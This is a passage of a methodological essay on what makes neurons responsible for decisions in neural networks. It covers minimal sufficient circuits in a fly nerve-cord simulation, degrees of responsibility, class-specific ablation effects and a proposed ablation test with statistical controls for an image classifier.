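Within the published circuit, all three interneurons are necessary. Each has a partner of the same type on the other side of the body, but swapping in the partner fails every time in the simulation, so similar neurons aren't always interchangeable. Adding 73 randomly chosen neurons to the published circuit does no harm, but 76 randomly chosen interneurons can't replace the three.

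However, being necessary within a minimal circuit is a much weaker property than being necessary in the whole network, because every member of a minimal sufficient set is necessary within that set by definition. The 149-neuron circuit, which also contains neuron 86, still succeeds in 31 of 32 trials without neuron 1167 and in all 32 without neuron 86, but it fails completely without both. The interaction $\gamma$ between them is about +0.82, close to the largest value these losses allow. Neurons 1167 and 86 are therefore a real example of the redundancy between A and B, except that 86 alone produces a somewhat weaker rhythm.

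Measuring recurrence reveals this substitution. Mahdavi and colleagues ran their search seven times from different random starting points. Five runs ended with 148 neurons, and the other two stalled at 319 and 4,046. Three of the five successful runs recovered the published circuit, and two kept neuron 86 in place of neuron 1167. The frequencies below follow from those five results, after the final tests establish which circuits are acceptable at each tolerance. The tolerance is the largest average loss of rhythm that still counts as success.

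| Tolerance | Acceptable solutions | 277 and 617 | 1167 | 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 5 | 100% | 60% | 40% |

The neurons are the same in both rows. With the stricter tolerance, 1167 looks indispensable and 86 looks irrelevant, but with the looser one they look like alternatives. Mahdavi and colleagues also found a third acceptable set at 0.10, with 149 neurons. Five runs are too few for precise percentages, but the dependence on tolerance isn't due to chance, because the 86 circuit's loss of 0.078 lies between the two limits.

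Even at a tolerance of 0.05, neuron 1167's 100% recurrence applies only to circuits of this size. Another search at that tolerance returned a 155-neuron solution that kept neurons 277, 617 and 86 but not 1167. Its loss was 0.046 in the coarser simulation that the team used for searching. A recurrence count over a whole Pareto front would combine larger solutions like this one with the smallest ones.

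It would also mix tolerances, because the solutions on a front differ widely in accuracy. A neuron that every accurate solution needs could fall below 100% frequency because less accurate solutions omit it.

### Four roles and a stable core

Mahdavi and colleagues propose sorting neurons into four roles, according to the damage from removing each one alone and its interactions with others:

- A *critical* neuron is one whose removal alone destroys the function.
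- A *synergistic* neuron can go by itself, but not together with a certain other neuron.
- A *dispensable* neuron can go without serious damage.
- An *inert* neuron makes no difference.

The name "synergistic" is a little misleading because it covers pairs that can replace each other, such as A and B. The paper doesn't state exactly how dispensable neurons differ from inert ones, but a dispensable neuron presumably improves the result slightly.

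A neuron's role depends on the circuit in which it is tested. Neuron 1167 is critical in the published circuit, but when neuron 86 is present, both become synergistic. Removing 86 alone from the 149-neuron circuit makes the rhythm only slightly worse, so anyone who tested it this way would probably call it dispensable.

The *stable core* is the set of neurons that recur in at least a chosen share of near-optimal solutions, called the cut-off. Mahdavi and colleagues don't report a stable core for the walking circuit, but their five successful runs allow a rough calculation. At a tolerance of 0.10 and a cut-off of 90%, the core contains neurons 277 and 617 in addition to the protected neurons. Lowering the cut-off to 60% adds neuron 1167, and lowering it to 40% adds neuron 86. A 90% cut-off would therefore miss both 1167 and 86, although the circuit needs at least one of them.

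The neurons that the search keeps also depend on the task. When the team required half of the usual motor neurons to oscillate, instead of requiring a minimum average rhythm, the search kept four interneurons rather than ten. A smaller solution isn't surprising, because this task is easier, but only three of the four neurons (277, 280 and 617) were also in the larger solution.

These results come from an unusually favourable case, in which three neurons account for nearly the whole function and there was a known answer for the searches to recover. A different simulation of the fly's nerve cord, with 2,488 neurons and no inhibition, had no such small group of dominant neurons. Removing 276 neurons chosen by the search eliminated 0.490 of the response, compared with 0.502 for 276 random neurons. A search in a network like that will still return masks, and some neurons may recur because the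 masks share ancestors, but the neurons it keeps are hardly more useful than the ones it discards.

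## What makes a neuron responsible for a class decision

A neuron can be responsible for a class decision in at least six senses, each requiring its own evidence. A high recurrence frequency supports only one. Ablating a single neuron establishes whether it is necessary, but this test assigns no responsibility to neurons that share a function. Computer scientists have developed a graded measure of responsibility for such cases. Ablating the neurons that Poyatos and colleagues highlighted would show which senses apply to them.

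### Six claims that sound alike

| Claim about the neuron | Evidence that supports it | Case where it holds but the next claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Its output predicts the class | Classifying new pictures from that output alone | Ten copies of one detector all predict the class, but a small mask needs only one of them, so each copy rarely recurs |
| It recurs in good solutions | A count over independent searches, well above the count with shuffled labels | B is in 75% of the minimal sets of the six-neuron head, but removing B alone leaves the prediction correct |
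| It is necessary | Ablating it alone destroys the prediction | Two neurons always output +1 and −1 and cancel out, so removing either causes an error, but a third neuron can do the whole task alone |
| It belongs to a minimal sufficient set | The prediction survives when all neurons outside the set are replaced, and fails if any member goes too | A neuron that every class needs |
| It affects this class more than others | Ablation damage, measured class by class | A neuron with a constant output and a large weight for one class |
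| It carries information from the picture to the decision | Inserting its output from a picture of another class moves the prediction towards that class | None follows, but the neuron may still be unnecessary if another carries the same information |

The third case can arise only where extra neurons sometimes hurt.

The last claim is the hardest to establish, because a neuron can pass several convincing tests without carrying any relevant information. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small language model answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the 12 outputs with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The outputs were typically 2.53 in size and varied by only 0.12 between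 questions, so the model depended on a nearly constant signal.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three language models. In one model, a group of five heads was important for adding and subtracting clock times. The task could be read from the heads' outputs, and restoring the leading head's normal output on the prompt repaired 82% of the ablation damage. Quirke then copied that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But copying the output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the head was transferring general context rather than the operation.

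Quirke tested roughly eight combinations of model and task this way, and none showed a clean transfer. The method did detect a transferable state in one of three small networks trained as a check, so it can find such states but may also miss them.

The equivalent test for an image classifier would take a neuron's output on a picture of a rock gesture and insert it while the network processes a picture of a paper gesture. The control would insert the neuron's output on a different picture of a paper gesture. If the neuron carries information about the gesture, inserting the rock output should move the prediction towards "rock" more than the control does.

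### Degrees of responsibility

In an election that ends 11–0, no single vote made the difference. By the plain test of whether the outcome would have changed without it, none of the 11 votes caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by allowing other changes first. If five voters switch sides, the vote is 6–5 and each remaining vote is decisive. They define the *degree of responsibility* as

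$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the vote in question. Each voter has a degree of 1/6 in the 11–0 election and each winning voter has a degree of 1 in a 6–5 election. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

For neurons, a change means removing another neuron. The six neurons N, A, B, C, D and E contribute 7, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the correct class wins if their total exceeds 10.5.

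| Neuron | Remove first | $k$ | Degree of responsibility | Index by Biradar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | nothing | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A | B | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | A | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | A, D and E | 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| D | A, C and E | 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| E | A, C and D | 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

For example, once A, D and E are removed, N, B and C together contribute 11. Removing C as well lowers the total to 10 and changes the prediction.

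The last column shows the Responsibility index of Biradar and colleagues, which differs from the degree of responsibility despite the similar name. The index is one divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains the neuron. N and A tie because together they form a sufficient set of two, although only N is necessary. The same calculation gives the degree of responsibility when applied to the minimal groups whose removal destroys the prediction. These groups are the relevant ones when the question is what would change the decision.

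The Responsibility index also produces many ties. In the experiment with a classifier designed to fool LIME, it ranked race first for 92.1% of defendants, but also ranked each of the two harmless features first for about 60% of them. The degree of responsibility has the same weakness because it considers only the smallest set of changes that makes a neuron decisive. It gives A and B the same score, although the Banzhaf index ranks A higher.

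Chockler and Halpern also discuss a case that resembles self-repair. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have shattered it. In a model that records only who threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree is 1 and Billy's is 0, because the test can hold "Billy's rock didn't hit" fixed while removing Suzy's throw.

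The same approach works for a backup neuron in a later layer. Suppose neuron F outputs $f = 1$, its backup G outputs $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-f)$, and the correct logit is $3(f+g)$. G outputs 0 while F is intact. Ablating F raises G's output to 1, so the logit stays at 3. If the researcher holds G at its normal output of 0, ablating F lowers the logit to 0, which shows that F produced the original decision. Gupta and colleagues likewise held backup heads at their normal outputs.

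### Explaining a decision and repairing it

These examples are a serious objection to equating responsibility with the effect of a single ablation. If A and B both detect fingers and either is enough, it would be odd to say that finger detection played no part in the decision. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the structural approach with the NESS test from legal theory, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. A neuron passes this test if it appears in at least one minimal sufficient set. All six neurons in the example pass, even C, whose removal alone lowers the logit by 1 and leaves the prediction correct.

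But someone who wants to repair a classifier by deleting one neuron needs a necessary neuron, and A isn't one, even though it is natural to call it a cause. The degree of responsibility is more useful here than a yes-or-no answer about whether a neuron is a cause, because its denominator, $k+1$, is the size of the smallest deletion that includes the neuron and changes the prediction, with every neuron in the deletion needed for the change. The smallest such deletion contains two neurons for A and four for C.

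An auditor checking whether a network relies on a cue, such as the background of a bird photograph, should report neurons A and B as a group if both respond to it, even though neither is necessary. Necessity is therefore too strict a standard for detecting reliance on a cue, although it is the right one for single-neuron repairs.

### Damage to one class

A *class-specific effect* compares the damage across classes. For a picture $x$ of class $c$, let the margin $m_c(x)$ be the logit of $c$ minus the highest logit of any other class. The damage to class $c$ from ablating neuron $j$ is the average fall in this margin over the pictures of that class:

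$$D_j^{(c)} = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{x \in c}\big[m_c(x) - m_c(x;\, a_j \text{ replaced})\big]$$

where $n_c$ is the number of pictures. The class-specific effect is then

$$S_j^{(c)} = D_j^{(c)} - \max_{c' \ne c} D_j^{(c')}$$

Quirke uses the same form to select attention heads, with tasks in place of classes. Ablating the five heads for clock times reduced the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on that task and by at most 0.486 on any other, so their selectivity was about 1.39.

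With the 27 plant classes, the largest of the 26 noisy estimates of damage to other classes will usually be too high, so subtracting it makes $S_j^{(c)}$ too low. Subtracting the average damage avoids most of this bias, but a neuron that two classes depend on equally would then seem specific to both. Reporting the damage for every class is best, as Zhou and colleagues did using accuracy as the measure.

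A large effect on a class doesn't mean that the neuron supports that class's score. Suppose a picture of the paper gesture gets a logit of 5 for "paper" and 4 for "scissors". One neuron lowers the scissors logit by 2 and has no connection to the paper logit. Ablating it raises "scissors" to 6, and the network misclassifies the picture. Accuracy on "paper" falls because a rival's score rose. If the rival stays the same, the two parts of the damage are easy to separate:

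$$\text{fall in margin} = \text{fall in correct logit} + \text{rise in rival logit}$$

Here the two parts are 0 and 2. In Yavuz's later experiments, both were large. Overwriting 12 neurons with values from a related question lowered the original answer's logit by a median of 3.7 and raised the alternative's by 4.1.

The distinction between supporting one class and suppressing another depends partly on a convention, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the prediction. If the classes are "rock", "paper" and "scissors", a neuron that lowers the "scissors" logit by 2 has the same effect on the decision as one that raises the other two logits by 2. This effect alone can't establish whether the neuron supports "paper" or suppresses "scissors", so a researcher who reports changes in single logits should first subtract the average logit over all classes.

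Grad-CAM heat maps can't establish which neurons are responsible for a class decision. In the paper example, the decisive neuron has no effect on the paper logit, so its map for "paper" would be blank. A map can also be bright for a neuron that the correct prediction doesn't need. Suppose neurons A and B output $a = 1.1$ and $b = 1$, the correct class's logit is $3\max(a,b)$, and the rival's logit is 2. Only A has a nonzero gradient, so A can have a bright map while B's is blank. Yet removing A only lowers the correct logit from 3.3 to 3, and the prediction stays correct.

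### One picture or the whole class

A neuron may be decisive for one picture and irrelevant to the next. Saying that a neuron is responsible for recognising the class "paper" therefore requires evidence from many pictures, ideally including the share on which ablating the neuron changes the prediction. An average effect isn't enough, because a neuron that raises the margin by 2 on half the pictures and lowers it by 2 on the rest has an average effect of zero.

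Averaging a neuron's degree of responsibility over pictures gives something closer to what Chockler and Halpern call the *degree of blame*, the expected responsibility of someone who doesn't know the exact situation. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Likewise, a neuron has an average of 0.1 if it is necessary on one picture in ten and plays no part in the rest, or if it has nine perfect substitutes on every picture. Changing a decision that depends on the neuron takes one deletion in the first case and ten in the second, so the average should be reported with the distribution over pictures.

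For each picture, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, choose a path of one neuron per layer whose neurons have a large joint influence on the output. Pictures from the same class tended to share influential paths, and classes with similar meanings had similar paths. This is another form of recurrence, across pictures instead of masks. A path that many classes share can't by itself explain how the network tells them apart.

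Their preliminary study also shows why any claim about which neurons are responsible for a decision has to specify the network. They ranked neurons by influence in two vision transformers with almost identical structures, trained on the same images but with different pretraining methods. The layers that contained most of the influential neurons in one model contained few of the influential neurons in the other.

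Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are more pessimistic about claims concerning one input. They sort claims using Judea Pearl's ladder, which runs from associations through interventions to counterfactuals, or what would have happened in the same case. They argue that an average ablation effect supports only an interventional claim, and that counterfactual claims about language models are largely unverifiable without further supervision. The difficulty is much smaller for a fixed image classifier, because a researcher can run the same picture with and without the neuron and observe both results. The researcher must still choose a replacement value for the neuron and, in deeper networks, which other neurons to hold fixed.

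### An ablation test for the recurring neurons

The test missing from the 2023 study could use the frozen ResNet-50 and one head trained on all 2,048 neurons. The head must stay the same during the first part of the experiment.

1. Take the ten most recurrent neurons for one dataset, and decide on the measures and replacement values before looking at any ablation result.
2. For each of the ten, list other neurons with similar average outputs and similar total outgoing weights. Draw 1,000 random sets of ten from these lists.
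3. Ablate each recurring neuron alone, then all ten together, using both average and resampled values. Do the same with the random sets.
4. Replace the outputs of all 2,048 neurons, then restore only the ten. Repeat with the random sets.
5. Measure everything on new pictures, which neither the search nor the training of the head has used.
6. Train new heads without the ten neurons, and others with only the ten. Repeat both with different random starting weights and with several random sets.

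Matching on output and weight size matters because removing neurons with high outputs and large weights tends to do more damage, whether or not they recur. But matching can also hide a real effect. If the search finds important neurons partly because a head gives them large weights, the matched neurons may be just as important. The researcher should therefore also compare the recurring neurons with completely random ones. If removing the recurring neurons does more damage than removing random neurons, but no more than removing matched ones, recurrence identifies important neurons but gives no more information than output and weight size.

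Two recent studies show how a weak control can mislead. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) examines the wiring of a fly larva's brain and compares named circuits with randomly rewired brains and arbitrary sets of neurons of the same size. One circuit stood out against the rewired brains but not against the arbitrary sets. Another result beat every rewired brain when only the best of three random seeds was used, but looked ordinary when all three were included. Repeating the first part of the ablation test with several separately trained heads would be a sensible precaution.

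Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, makes a stronger case for repeating the entire selection procedure in the control. The study gave language models multiple-choice questions with a cue, a sentence saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. In one model, a direction in the internal values predicted the cue almost perfectly, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a similar random direction. But a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. The equivalent control here is to run the search with shuffled class labels and put its ten most recurrent neurons through the same ablations, because the search might favour neurons that have large effects on any classification.

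To measure the effect of restoring the ten, the researcher can use two scores from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Let $M(S)$ be the average margin when the neurons in set $S$ keep their outputs and all the others take their average values. With $\varnothing$ for no neurons and "all" for the intact layer, the scores are

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M(S)-M(\varnothing)}{M(\text{all})-M(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{M(\text{all except } S)-M(\varnothing)}{M(\text{all})-M(\varnothing)}$$

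A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Arora and colleagues came close to these values with about 200 neurons on a test of whether Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects. In contrast, when the head computes $3\max(a,b)$ and zeros replace the removed activations, a circuit containing only the redundant neuron A scores 1 on both measures, because A is enough by itself and the head also works without it.

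The possible results would support different explanations of the recurrence:

| Hypothesis about the ten neurons | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Some are necessary | Ablating one changes many predictions, far more than ablating a control neuron does |
| They can replace each other | Single ablations do little, but ablating all ten does much more damage than the single effects add up to |
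| The head uses them, but others can replace them | Ablating all ten does little, while restoring only the ten preserves far more predictions than restoring a control set |
| New heads can use them, but this head hardly does | They match the controls in this head, but new heads trained on the ten beat new heads trained on control sets |
| No other neurons carry the same information | New heads trained on the other 2,038 neurons stay less accurate than the original |
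| They recur through ancestry or luck | They are no better than the controls in any part of the test |

More than one of these can be true, since some of the ten neurons may be necessary while others are replaceable. The fourth would be unsurprising if the search retrained the head for every mask, and would leave the explanation of the original head unsupported.

ResNet-50 has to process each picture only once, and every later step runs only the small head, so collecting the new pictures would take much more effort than running the ablations.

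### Too few pictures for accuracy

The original test sets are too small for some of these comparisons. SRSMAS, the coral dataset, has 76 test pictures in 14 classes, or between five and six per class. One picture changes a class's accuracy by about 18 percentage points, so a real effect of ten points would be indistinguishable from no effect. Pooling the five splits would give about 29 pictures per class, but each split has its own training set and needs its own head, so the pooled result would not describe a single network.

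RPS, the hand-gesture dataset, has 372 test pictures. At the reported accuracy of 95.4%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.954 \times 0.046}{372}} \approx 0.011$$

or about one percentage point. It is about 1.9 points for a single gesture if the three are equally common.

Comparing predictions on the same pictures before and after ablation is much more sensitive than comparing the two accuracies. Suppose ablating the ten neurons makes six correct predictions wrong and corrects none. Accuracy falls by 1.6 points, which is hardly more than the standard error of 1.5 points for a difference between two separate samples. But if losses and gains were equally likely, the probability of all six changes going in the same direction would be 1 in 32, so the six losses are reasonable evidence of damage.

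Paired changes in logits are better still, because every picture contributes even if its prediction stays the same. Suppose the margins on five pictures of one coral fall by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The average fall is 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.2. If all five margins started above 1.2, accuracy wouldn't change. Five pictures may still be a poor sample of that coral, and several similar pictures of one specimen would provide less evidence than the same number of independent pictures.

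Detecting small effects requires larger samples. If the fall in margin varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 1, detecting an average fall of 0.2 with 80% probability takes about 200 pictures per class. Among the original test sets, only PAINTING comes close, with an average of 171 pictures per class.

Testing ten neurons on 14 coral classes makes 140 comparisons, and about seven would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The researcher should use a stricter threshold or choose a few neurons and classes in advance.

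### Standards in neuroscience and interpretability research

Neuroscientists have long argued about similar claims. In *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay explains that researchers usually infer necessity from silencing cells, and sufficiency from activating them or adding them back. Sufficiency in this sense is weaker than in a sufficient set, because the rest of the brain stays in place. Activating part of the brainstem may make a mouse cry, but only if the mouse has working lungs and vocal cords. Lindsay concludes that sufficiency is always conditional, and worries that researchers can't observe most of the conditions.

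Others disagree about how much this matters. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reject a proposal to drop the phrase from neuroscience. Gomez-Marin objects more broadly to treating such claims as the standard for explaining behaviour, and distinguishes between what researchers do, what they say and what they mean. The practical part of the criticism applies less to a frozen classifier, where a researcher can record and control every other neuron. But a researcher who reports that ten neurons are sufficient must still state the head and the values that replaced the other 2,038.

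Recent proposals for interpretability research are stricter about controls and wording. Eftekharizadeh requires researchers to fix the method before using the test data and to analyse those data once. A positive result counts only to the extent that it exceeds a matched control, and researchers must check that both interventions changed the network by similar amounts. If a control fails, the claim is only "not established". That wording suits claims about what information a network uses, because the information might take a route that nobody tested. It is too cautious for claims about whether a neuron is necessary for the prediction on a single picture, because if the prediction survives the specified ablation, the neuron isn't necessary under that ablation.

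Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. On their ladder, a recurrence count is evidence of association, while the claim that the recurring neurons decide the class is at least interventional. Mahdavi and colleagues offer a good model for wording. They list the evidence for each claim beside its scope and state that their results describe a simulator, not an animal.

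Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, focus on unstated assumptions. They want every paper to say whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one and explain what follows if they fail. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for another 30 papers, but they checked only abstracts and basic details for those, which can't establish what the full texts contain.

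For the ten recurring neurons, the claim would be causal, and the researcher would test it by ablating them while keeping the weights fixed. This test assumes that the replacement values don't themselves cause the damage, which the researcher can check by using both averages and resampled values. It also assumes that no neurons outside the ten can replace them. If others can, ablating all ten may have no effect even though the head uses every one of them.
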